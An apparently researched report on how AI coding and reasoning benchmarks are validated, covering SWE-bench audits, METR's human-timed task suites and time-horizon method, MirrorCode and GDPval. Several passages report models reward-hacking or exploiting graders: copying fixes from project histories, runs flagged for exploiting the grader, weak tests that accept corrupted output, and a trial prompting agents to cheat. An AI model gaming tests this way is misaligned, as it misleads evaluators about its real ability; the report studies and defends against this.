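Models and people shared the work in the final round of checking. One AI agent compared each instruction with its tests and reference solution. A second model read the failed attempts of strong coding agents and judged whether the model or the task was at fault. The second method found 39 tasks that the first had missed. In one, the instruction is to fall back on the name of an application's folder. Two of the four setups tested did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test required `Sample` because the original developers' code removes the `.app` ending.

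The two checks together flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three contracted engineers then reviewed every flag and rejected those on 45 of the tasks. Dan and colleagues tested each rewritten instruction by giving it to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and kept the change only if that engineer's code passed the hidden tests. The 2024 campaign did not include this kind of fresh attempt, which catches problems that reviewers all miss because they already know the answer.

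The engineers spent 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. That would cost about $30,000 at the roughly $75 an hour implied by Oliva and colleagues' estimate for the 2024 labelling. The 404 hours may not include an earlier round in which engineers revised 387 tasks, but even several times that amount would be trivial for Scale or for any lab that relied on the scores. The engineers were professional programmers in the relevant languages, not maintainers of the projects, which weakens Oliva and colleagues' conclusion that such work is impractical without contributors to each codebase.

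Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 tasks that remain, partly because newer models are better and partly because of the repairs. Dan and colleagues repaired the instructions of 27 tasks, 18 of which no setup they tried had solved beforehand. All five systems in their comparison solved one repaired task once its instruction said to drop the `.app` ending.

The clean benchmark was of little use for ranking the best models. Dan and colleagues selected the 51 hardest tasks to spread out the scores, but still could not separate the top four systems, and concede that this would take harder tasks. Validation can establish that a task is fair, but someone still has to design fair tasks that frontier models can't do.

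### Errors in tasks that experts wrote

OpenAI blamed the problems with both benchmarks on drawing tasks from issues and tests that developers had written for each other. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for evaluating models. OpenAI had already used privately written tasks in GDPval, its benchmark of professional work.

FrontierMath suggests that this would not solve the problem. Expert mathematicians wrote its problems from scratch, with funding from OpenAI, and other mathematicians reviewed them. A model can run code while it works, but the grader only checks a final answer, so much less can go wrong than in a code repository. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, had reviewers recheck a random sample and still found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

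In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. Human reviewers then went through the dataset. The June changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350.

The two error rates may count different things, since some of the 135 corrections could be minor, but different definitions alone can't easily explain a gap between 5% and 42%. A second mathematician seems to have been a poor check on the first, much as a third annotator was a poor check on the other two in 2024.

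Purpose-written coding tasks have problems too. In June 2026, before OpenAI's second audit, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its index with DeepSWE, a benchmark from the company Datacurve, because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. Datacurve wrote and reviewed DeepSWE's instructions itself. According to *TestJack* (2026), a study of the graders in coding benchmarks, 29 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks (25.7%) still have an underspecified instruction. This fault is milder than the ones OpenAI found. *TestJack* counts a requirement as ambiguous when the instruction doesn't state it and most models that pass the task ignore it, so the official tests evidently don't reject those models, though it is unclear whether their solutions are right.

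Expertise may contribute to the problem. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, argue that specialists leave out context without noticing because they take so much of it for granted. Their auditing agent examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 14.1% of coding tasks, 38.4% of tasks from professional work and 41.5% of medical tasks. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agent's reports are mostly unconfirmed and the medical and professional tasks may be harder to grade.

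### Is validation hard, or is it getting cheap?

The audits could mean that validation is harder than its funders supposed. They could also mean that models are making validation cheap, and that the faults came to light in 2026 because they had become easy to find. The evidence for the first reading is strong. OpenAI, Scale and Epoch are well funded and used skilled reviewers, yet each released a benchmark in which a substantial share of the tasks were faulty.

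They may not have tried very hard, though. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro without reporting a review of its tests, then took only a few months to find that 30% of the tasks were broken. The calculation above may explain why nobody had looked sooner. While models fail most sound tasks, fixing the broken ones hardly changes their scores, so there is little reason to pay for an audit.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that five models audited 50 complex scientific tasks for less than $15. The same project found 12 defects in another benchmark, ScienceAgentBench, that the benchmark's authors later confirmed, including some that made tasks unsolvable. Wang and colleagues' agent picked out both pylint-4551 and sympy-18199 without searching the web. OpenAI says flaws are easier to detect than they were even a short time ago.

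The reports are not yet good enough to act on without human review. When Wang and colleagues had people check 56 of the major faults their agent had reported, 73% were fully correct. The agent found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had independently set out to fix. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of models did better on known cases, catching 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagging 4% of the sound ones, but their catch rate fell to 78% on tasks from SWE-bench Pro. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the current maintainers of Terminal-Bench also divide the work between agents and people. One agent gathers evidence about a task, another audits it and a third challenges the verdict and runs the reference solution. The maintainers then review the proposed repair.

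Models have made suspicious tasks easy to find, but people still decide which suspicions are right. Reviewing only those tasks takes people much less work than reading every task three times, though how much less depends on the type of fault.

A program can prove that a test is too weak by submitting a wrong solution that passes. *Veritas* (2026), a system that builds and audits graders, works this way. One agent looks for weaknesses in the grader, and another tries to refute each finding. Where possible, the system turns each finding that survives into a concrete solution and runs it against the real grader. It confirmed that 6 of the 66 tasks it audited in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accept a corrupted output.

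There is no equivalent proof that a test is too strict. Aggarwal and Hu point out that a failed patch may be wrong, or it may be correct and unfairly rejected. To decide which, someone has to read an informally worded instruction and judge how a reasonable developer would have understood it.

This difference favours labs that want tasks for training, because exploitable tests do the most harm in training and software can confirm them by itself. For evaluators, unfairly strict tests are the bigger problem, and finding them still takes human judgment.

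## METR's task suites and the timing of human experts

METR pays skilled people to do its tasks from start to finish and times them, whereas the 93 developers who screened SWE-bench estimated how long each fix would take without having to write it. METR needs these times because it measures a model by the length of task the model can complete, in hours of human work. For readers who haven't seen the tasks, a job that takes an engineer two hours is easier to picture than a score of 60%.

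Timing people costs far more than asking them to read. The cost also rises as models improve, because METR then needs tasks that take people longer.

### Three sets of tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Content | Who did the timed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
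| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning | Outside contractors |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended machine-learning research | Outside contractors |
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of software work | METR employees |

An HCAST task has the same parts as the login example. One task, which takes people 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. Another, which takes eight hours, is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs up to 30 times faster on a graphics chip. METR wanted tasks that resemble useful work, so someone with a few years' experience in the field could do most of them.

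RE-Bench tasks are open-ended, and people have eight hours to get the best score they can. One task is to make a model's training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does.

SWAA stands for "software atomic actions". A typical question is which of four files probably contains a password. METR added these questions because GPT-2 and GPT-3 fail almost every longer task. Its staff wrote 71 of them without looking at how models performed, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. Kwa and colleagues point out that many benchmarks keep only the questions that current models get wrong, which biases any comparison with people.

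At least one person completed each of the 170 tasks from the instructions provided. Many of these people were METR's own staff or worked under looser conditions, so METR left their attempts out of its official count of timed attempts.

### How METR times a person

METR calls a recorded human attempt a baseline and the person who makes it a baseliner. For the HCAST tasks, it hired professionals with an average of about five years' experience, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A baseliner works in the same environment as the AI agent, with the same instructions, and tries to reach a target score. METR records the screen and audio so that reviewers can check for cheating, such as the use of banned AI tools. It pays a bonus for success and another for finishing faster than other baseliners.

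The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If two people succeed, one in two hours and the other in eight, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8), or four hours, while the ordinary average is five. People's times on the same task tend to differ by multiples. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted models' performance better than the ordinary average did.

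METR left failed attempts out of its estimates of how long tasks take human experts. People often fail for reasons that don't apply to a model, such as boredom or an interruption, and measuring how the chance of success grows with time would take many more attempts.

METR handled the other two sets, RE-Bench and SWAA, differently. It counts every RE-Bench task as eight hours long and sets the pass mark at the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours on it. These people could use AI tools, which may have raised the mark. For SWAA, METR built a web app to time people, because its usual recording setup adds several seconds to every attempt and some of the tasks take only one or two seconds.

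### From human times to a time horizon

Once each task has a length, METR runs each model on it several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = σ((log h − log t) × β)

Here p is the chance that the agent completes a task, and t is how long the task takes a human. The agent's time horizon is h, and β sets how steeply its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number x into a probability. The baselines supply t, and the agent's passes and failures determine h and β.

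When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the logarithms cancel and p is 50%. If the logarithms are natural, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal (h / t)^β. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon and β is 1. Its odds are 2 to 1 (67%) on a one-hour task, 1 to 2 (33%) on a four-hour task, and 4 to 1 (80%) on a half-hour task, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

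Many tasks are variants of one another, such as crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n. On the original suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Educational testers often infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right, using a method called item response theory. METR could rank models that way without timing anyone, but it could not then express the results in hours.

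### What 2,529 hours bought

Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 baselines, which took 2,529 hours in total. The main text lists 558 baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench together, of which 286 (51%) succeeded, and 249 for SWAA, of which 236 succeeded. An appendix lists 286 successes from about 460 attempts (62%) for HCAST alone. Most of the roughly 100 extra attempts in the main text's count may come from RE-Bench, where people had no target to reach.

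Kwa and colleagues had baselines for 148 of 169 tasks (they give the total as both 169 and 170). They estimated the lengths of the other 21, all from HCAST, using earlier trial runs and similar tasks.

SWAA baselines last seconds, so nearly all of the 2,529 hours went into the 83 or so HCAST and RE-Bench tasks that had a baseline. That is about 30 hours of skilled work per task, excluding METR's time writing the tasks and reviewing the recordings. Oliva and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's annotators worked a similar total, 2,265 hours, but on 1,699 tasks, or about 80 minutes per task.

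METR paid baseliners for up to eight hours per task, though Kwa and colleagues don't give the hourly rate. Another METR study, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, assumed that skilled labour costs $150 an hour. At that rate, the baselines would have cost roughly $380,000, or $4,600 per timed task. METR has also offered bounties to outsiders who write tasks for it.

This cost falls between Redwood's two prices for a whole training environment, $1,000 and $10,000, and covers only the timing. Labs don't need to know how long humans take on training tasks, which is partly why timing them is distinctive to evaluators.

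METR also needs people each time it tests a model. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes six runs per task and about a thousand in total. Software flags runs that may have exploited the grader, and several people check the flagged ones. Testing one model usually takes at least one to two weeks.

### Whose hours the clock measures

Under METR's payment scheme, a contractor stuck on a hard task could expect to earn more by making a quick guess and moving on to the next one.

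Kwa and colleagues show the effect by applying their formula to the baseliners. People paid for up to eight hours per task should have a time horizon of around eight hours, but the baseliners' was about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider this figure artificially low and attribute much of the gap to the incentives.

However, some of the failures must have been genuine. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded, so the recorded times come from a minority who may have been unusually quick. If so, METR underestimates both the length of the tasks and the models' time horizons.

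In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that counting the failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that stretches all the times by the same factor leaves the growth rate unchanged. But if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the doubling time could be wrong as well. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

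Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the results depend on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR's own evidence shows that completion times depend heavily on who does the task. It compared how long contractors and maintainers took to resolve five recent issues from one of its internal code repositories. Overall, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. In the simplest issue, which involved adding comments to ten files, a maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor needed 93.

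Only four of the comparisons have times for both groups, and in one of those the contractor's work wasn't good enough to merge, but the gap is still too large to be an accident. The models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', so a "two-hour task" is best understood as one that takes a capable newcomer two hours, as METR also advises on its results page.

The maintainers also graded more consistently. When several of them scored the same solutions, their scores correlated at 88 to 91%, compared with 50 to 60% for contractors. This supports Oliva and colleagues' finding, from labelling SWE-Gym tasks, that reviewers agree more about code they know.

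METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found another problem with short tasks. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain a result in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), which fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, human time barely predicted how hard a task was for AI, but outside that range the relationship was close to METR's assumption. Careful timing is therefore most informative for long tasks, which METR has timed least.

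### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released a second version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15 tasks and revised 53. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 a new time and 13 both. METR says it generally made these changes because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack.

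METR rewrote or removed 55 of its original 170 tasks, or 32%, not counting 13 where only the time changed. OpenAI judged about 30% of SWE-bench Pro to be broken. METR's figure probably includes smaller faults, but the comparison suggests that even a human solution to every task is not enough to validate a task suite. One person's success proves that a task is possible, but not that the next person will read the instruction the same way or that the grader will reject a cheat.

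The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but the number with a human baseline fell from six to five. METR estimated how long the other 26 would take. These estimates are the same kind of label that OpenAI collected for SWE-bench Verified, although METR could sometimes draw on the time of an earlier trial run. The eight-hour limit on paid time may be one reason so few of the long tasks had baselines.

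With the new suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 also fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR had also changed its testing software, but it attributes most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which it says is natural when a team adds tasks without rigid selection criteria.

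METR's choice of tasks shortened the doubling time by up to a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments to the human times. The new figure is within the original margin of error (129 to 211 days), but that margin allows for a completely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks stayed the same. For the headline trend, judgement in selecting tasks seems to matter at least as much as precise timing.

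Even the larger suite soon had too few difficult tasks. A task is most informative about a model's ability when the model passes it about half the time. In a logistic model, the information from one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 98%. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 98% of its attempts at the 82 tasks shorter than four minutes, so each of those attempts gave about a thirteenth as much information as an attempt at a task it passes half the time.

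The relevant part of the suite can therefore be very small. The critical essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models' horizons rose from one hour to four during 2025, and that the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range.

By early 2026 the best models had moved past METR's task suite, which had so few tasks near their limits that small choices in the analysis had begun to affect the estimates noticeably. METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's David Rein insisted that people should take the description "extremely noisy" literally. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

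METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already described the new suite as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Expert labour of this kind loses value quickly. The human times remain correct, but most of the tasks METR paid people to complete no longer help tell the best models apart.

### The cost of timing longer tasks

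Suppose a task takes 40 hours and half of the people who try it succeed. To get three successful baselines, METR would need six attempts on average, or 240 hours if failures take as long as successes. Thirty such tasks would take 7,200 hours, nearly three times the total in the original paper.

The hours per task equal the number of successes wanted times the task's length, divided by the success rate. The table uses three successes and the $150 rate from METR's other study.

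| Task length | Success rate | Hours per task | Hours for 30 tasks | Cost for 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% | 48 | 1,440 | $216,000 |
| 40 hours | 50% | 240 | 7,200 | $1.08 million |
| 40 hours | 25% | 480 | 14,400 | $2.16 million |
| 160 hours | 50% | 960 | 28,800 | $4.32 million |

These figures could be too high, because people who fail tend to stop early. If those people gave up halfway through on average, the 40-hour task would need 180 hours instead of 240. But a 50% success rate is optimistic for a week-long task, because METR's baseliners often did worse on much shorter ones.

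METR could also settle for one success per task, which would cut every figure in the table by two-thirds. ErnestScribbler's analysis implies that people's times on the same task typically differ by a factor of about 2.3, so a single time is an unreliable estimate for any one task. Across thirty tasks, though, most of these errors would cancel out unless they were all in the same direction.

The cost also keeps growing, which is a bigger difficulty. If horizons double every 131 days, they grow almost sevenfold in a year, so a suite needs tasks nearly seven times as long to keep up. Timing human experts on the same number of tasks then costs nearly seven times as much.

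### Whether money would solve it

In April 2026, critics asked why METR hadn't fixed its shortage of long tasks, arguing that it had the money and could easily add more. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes METR as a 30-person non-profit funded mainly by private philanthropies. It accepts free computing credits from AI companies, but no money. In its *November 2025 progress report*, METR asked donors for funding and said that each main area of its work could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026.

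With a budget of that size, timing thirty week-long tasks would cost about a fifth of one area's money, and timing thirty month-long tasks would cost most of it. The critics therefore seem right that METR could afford to time week-long tasks, though perhaps not month-long ones.

METR staff replied that they were working on it, but that long tasks are hard to make and take researchers' time as well as money. The incomplete baselines for HCAST and RE-Bench had already taken several researcher-years. The staff expected the difficulty of writing and timing tasks to grow exponentially, while the results would mean less, because most jobs that take a person more than 16 hours aren't self-contained. They had also tried building long tasks without human baselines, in the MirrorCode project with Epoch AI, but models partly saturated it during development.

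The reply is more convincing about designing tasks than about timing them. Twenty contractors working 40 hours a week could complete 7,200 hours of work in nine weeks, but finding thirty suitable tasks is harder. METR's tasks have to make sense to an outsider, have an answer that a program can grade, and form a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could each do one.

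Real week-long jobs rarely meet these conditions, because they depend on colleagues and on knowledge of a particular codebase. Timing outsiders on such a job would also be very expensive. If contractors take at least five times as long as maintainers, as they did on METR's own issues, each attempt at a maintainer's 40-hour week of work would take 200 hours or more. METR's staff have some interest in describing their work as difficult, and they don't say how many hours went to writing tasks and how many to timing them. But their account fits what METR did in Time Horizon 1.1, when it more than doubled the number of long tasks and estimated most of their completion times.

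Timed baselines are expensive, but a large AI lab could easily pay any of the sums in the table. Labs may be limited more by the supply of long, self-contained tasks, which is harder to increase with money alone.

### Why METR keeps most tasks private

METR shares only a small subset of its HCAST tasks, on request. Kwa and colleagues explain that withholding the rest makes accidental or deliberate training on them less likely. METR also bars the companies that run open models for its tests from keeping any of the data.

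In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus calls the premise of METR's time-horizon chart flawed but praises the "admirable care" behind the problems, which experts proposed, vetted and edited over several rounds.

Leaked tasks would hurt METR more than most benchmark makers. SWE-bench's builders could use a program to collect another thousand tasks from GitHub, but METR would have to spend about 30 hours timing each replacement. Also, because only 14 tasks cover the range that matters, memorising two of them can noticeably lengthen a model's measured time horizon.

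Secrecy only partly protects the tasks, because METR has published a short description of each HCAST task. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a lab could read these descriptions, see that many of the tasks in the important range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, and pay a vendor for similar ones. The essay gives no evidence that any lab has done this to improve its horizon, and notes that labs have other reasons to train on such tasks. This training would affect METR's measurements in much the same way whatever the motive.

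According to one of the time-horizon paper's main authors, labs can train on anything that a program can grade, so METR has to make its gradable tasks more realistic than the labs' own training tasks to avoid overstating a model's real-world ability. He says this is hard. If he is right, evaluators are competing with labs at task design and are not assured of a lead.

METR's policy also limits how much its labour can help the labs, which can imitate the private tasks but can't train on them.

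### The November 2026 update

METR expanded its tests again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evidence on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

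In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored them and considered none useful. This is direct evidence that models could not yet take over the creative part of METR's work, at least by its researchers' standards. But the researchers are demanding judges, and they were looking for evaluations useful to METR, not for training tasks in bulk.

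## MirrorCode, long tasks built from existing programs

MirrorCode gets around METR's shortage of long tasks by reusing software that people have already written, so its builders didn't need experts to invent week-long tasks or spend weeks doing them while being timed. A model must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code, and its version must print exactly what the original prints. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, which also funded it. Rein (2026) announced the first results in *MirrorCode* in April, and the full benchmark followed in June.

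### How an old program becomes a task

The 25 target programs run from a command line and include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and compression software. One of them, gotree, reads and edits evolutionary trees. An agent assigned to gotree gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It can try any command, see what gotree prints, and write code that prints the same thing. It has no internet access, so it can't look up the original code.

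Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI took test inputs from the programs' own test suites and from real-world data, and generated others with the help of language models. The agent's version has to match the original program's output character for character, including error messages. The agent can score its code against the visible tests while it works. About a third of the tests stay hidden, so the agent can't pass by storing a table of known answers.

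The original program therefore saves experts from writing a reference solution, since it passes every test by definition, and from writing the grader's answers. It also lets the agent clear up whatever the documentation leaves vague. In the SWE-bench task scikit-learn-14520, for example, an agent that could run the fixed program could have copied the deprecation warning it had no way to guess.

A working original proves that some program can pass the tests, but a test can still be unfair if it depends on behaviour that an agent would discover only by trying the right input. For example, a program might treat dates before 1900 differently when neither the documentation nor the visible tests mention it. A careful engineer might never try such a date, and would then fail a hidden test that used one. The builders also have to leave out any command whose output changes between runs, such as one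 that prints the current time, because a second run of the original would not match the first.

The tests can also miss faults. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a finite set of tests shows agreement only on the inputs it covers.

An agent could also cheat by submitting a program that calls the original. Epoch prevents this by moving the agent's code to a separate sandbox that doesn't contain the original before scoring it. In a trial, Epoch told agents to get a high score by cheating, and none succeeded.

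### Budgets and results

Many coding benchmarks spend only $1 to $10 on an attempt, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, even when the task would take a person weeks. MirrorCode allows far more spending, and one attempt at one of the largest tasks ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a Go program with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. The work took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

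This attempt failed under MirrorCode's rule, which counts a task as solved only if every test passes. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and missed one about an obscure command for editing dates. According to the builders' totals, quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*, 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect attempt, and four more, which must include gotree, had an attempt that scored over 99%.

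The rule is very strict for programs with many tests. If a rebuilt program had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,001 tests, and the tests were independent, it would pass all of them only about 13.5% of the time. One unfair test can also make a program count as unsolved, so checking the tests matters more than it would if models earned partial credit.

Reports differ on whether any model has rebuilt the largest programs. Clark quotes the builders as saying that Opus 4.7 successfully rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple that is larger than gotree. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that no model solved any of the large tasks. Both could be true if Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl almost perfectly, as it did with gotree, or if Epoch classes pkl as medium-sized.

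At launch, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56%, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. All the models tested could reliably rebuild the small programs. They had the most trouble with ruff, which checks and formats Python code, and also struggled with a mathematics package and an email authentication library.

Epoch now keeps a leaderboard with different rules, and warns that its scores are not comparable with those in the original paper.

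| | Original paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | 15, leaving out the small ones |
| Languages the model must write in | Six for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Budget per attempt | 1 billion tokens, except for large programs | 10 billion tokens |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

MirrorCode saves on human labour but needs a lot of computing power. The leaderboard has 30 tasks, and Epoch runs each one three times. Testing one model would cost about $23,000 if every attempt cost as much as gotree did, and $234,000 at $2,600 an attempt.

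### What an estimate of 2 to 17 weeks is worth

In an interview on Epoch AI's podcast before the release, Tom Adamczewski, who led the engineering, called the estimates of how long the tasks would take people guesses. "We don't have data on this," he said. He thought an engineer would need multiple weeks for another program of about 16,000 lines, which converts Markdown text into web pages, but called this extremely speculative. More work may have gone into the published range for gotree. For the hardest programs, Epoch gives the time as "months" on its benchmark page but "weeks to months" in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

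At 40 hours a week, 2 to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours, an 8.5-fold range. If a model could rebuild programs like gotree half the time, its time horizon for this kind of work could be anywhere from 80 to 680 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 131 days, horizons take about 13 months to grow 8.5-fold, so we can't tell from the gotree result whether a model is on METR's trend or a year ahead of it.

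Some engineers are much faster than others, which may explain part of the range. Averaging over 25 programs would reduce the error if some guesses were too high and others too low, but the same few people may consistently guess too high or too low. The SWE-bench annotators, for example, guessed too low on three of the four tasks that METR's engineers attempted. Replacing the guess for gotree with a single timed attempt would cost between $12,000 and $102,000 at $150 an hour.

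Adamczewski wanted a type of task that could grow from ten-line programs to the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. The original program's line count is easy to measure, but it can be a misleading guide to difficulty. Clark lists pkl at 61,000 lines and qsv_select, which only selects and reorders columns of data, at 87,000. The larger figure presumably includes the rest of the toolkit that qsv_select belongs to.

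MirrorCode can still show progress in AI models without human completion times. Epoch says that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, compared with 56% for Opus 4.7.

### What models may remember

The original programs are open source, so the models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch screened the programs for evidence of memorisation. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen, and failed to rebuild programs that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

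This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't show how much memorisation helped. Models are most likely to memorise popular programs, and some of those may be too large or complicated to rebuild even with help from memory. A stronger test would compare programs of similar difficulty that differ in how well the models have memorised them. A model might also have memorised how a program is organised without being able to reproduce its code.

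Changing the programming language gives some protection against memorization. A model rebuilding gotree in Ada can't just reproduce the original Go code, though it could translate code it has memorized. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several languages, at a cost of $100 to $400.

Epoch keeps three of the 25 programs as a private test set. This makes it harder for labs to train on those tasks, but doesn't help if the models have already learned from the programs' public code.

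### A narrow kind of work

The exact specification that makes MirrorCode easy to grade also makes it unlike most software jobs. Developers usually have to work out what a program should do, often with other people, and they seldom have a finished copy to consult. Adamczewski said that models can keep working on MirrorCode tasks for so long partly because they can track their progress.

ProgramBench, a similar benchmark with 200 tasks, gives agents only the program and its documentation. Yang and colleagues report that no model fully solved any task in the original evaluation. MirrorCode's visible tests may be one reason models do better on it, but the benchmarks could also differ in other ways, such as the budget for each attempt.

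MirrorCode also grades only a program's output, so unmaintainable code can score as well as clean code. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, said on the podcast that the results apply to software with a precise specification or set of tests. He considers that worth knowing in itself, for instance when deciding how much programming to hand over to AI.

METR instead intended to use MirrorCode to add longer tasks to its time-horizon suite. The staff member who told critics in April that models had partly saturated MirrorCode also said that it had unfortunately turned out less representative of the suite's existing tasks.

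Taken literally, this means that MirrorCode doesn't resemble METR's other tasks, which include cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, not that it is a bad benchmark or that its tasks are broken. But if METR had used it to supply the suite's long tasks, the tasks would have changed in kind as they got longer, and models that are unusually good at exactly specified work would have appeared to have much longer time horizons. The staff member may also have meant, more loosely, that MirrorCode is less realistic than the existing tasks.

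Adamczewski said that models had already saturated many of the project's early tasks, and that even a developer who allows for rapid progress can make tasks too easy.

### The work that people still did

People still had to choose the programs. Adamczewski said models did not have great taste in suggesting them, but their knowledge of software was broad enough that he could ask for a long list and pick from it. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already made suggestions that met more of his criteria. The name of the mathematics task, giac_subset, suggests someone also had to decide how much of a large program to include.

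Much of the remaining work was engineering. Adamczewski was the main person on the project with a lot of engineering experience, and he thought having three engineers would have made it much faster. He was less sure that a 20-person team at an AI lab would gain as much by growing to 50 or 100. Pressed for a number, he guessed that AI tools had doubled his own speed, but added that METR's research had found that people are bad at judging this.

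AI labs already employ many software engineers, so they should find this labour easier to supply than the labour for METR's timed attempts or for long tasks written from scratch. They can also copy the design, because Epoch has released the code and 22 of the programs. Yang and colleagues have since used an automatic pipeline to build 1,648 training environments of the same kind.

The method works only where there is something to copy. Epoch's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* has no reference solutions because nobody has solved its problems. Burnham said that the main difficulty is thinking of an interesting unsolved problem whose answer a program can check, and that models are not very good at this. Many mathematicians can contribute at once, but Burnham reviews every problem himself, which limits how fast the collection can grow. He guessed that it would be six months to three years, probably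 closer to three, before someone could simply ask an AI system to build a benchmark in a given field.

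## GDPval, a lab's own expert-written tasks

Most office work has no finished program to copy or tests to run. For GDPval, released in September 2025, OpenAI had people from 44 occupations write tasks from their own jobs, had other experts review them, and paid more experts to grade the answers. GDPval is the most direct test so far of whether an AI lab can do an evaluator's work itself.

### Tasks from people's own jobs

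To choose the occupations for *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then picked the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. The occupations range from software developers to nurses and film editors.

Applicants needed at least four years' experience and had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten. Its experts averaged 14 years in their occupation, compared with about five for METR's baseliners.

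A GDPval task has a request, often with files attached, and a deliverable, which is the expert's own answer. In one example from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, an audio technician must draw a one-page stage plot for a touring band, with every microphone, monitor and numbered input in the right place.

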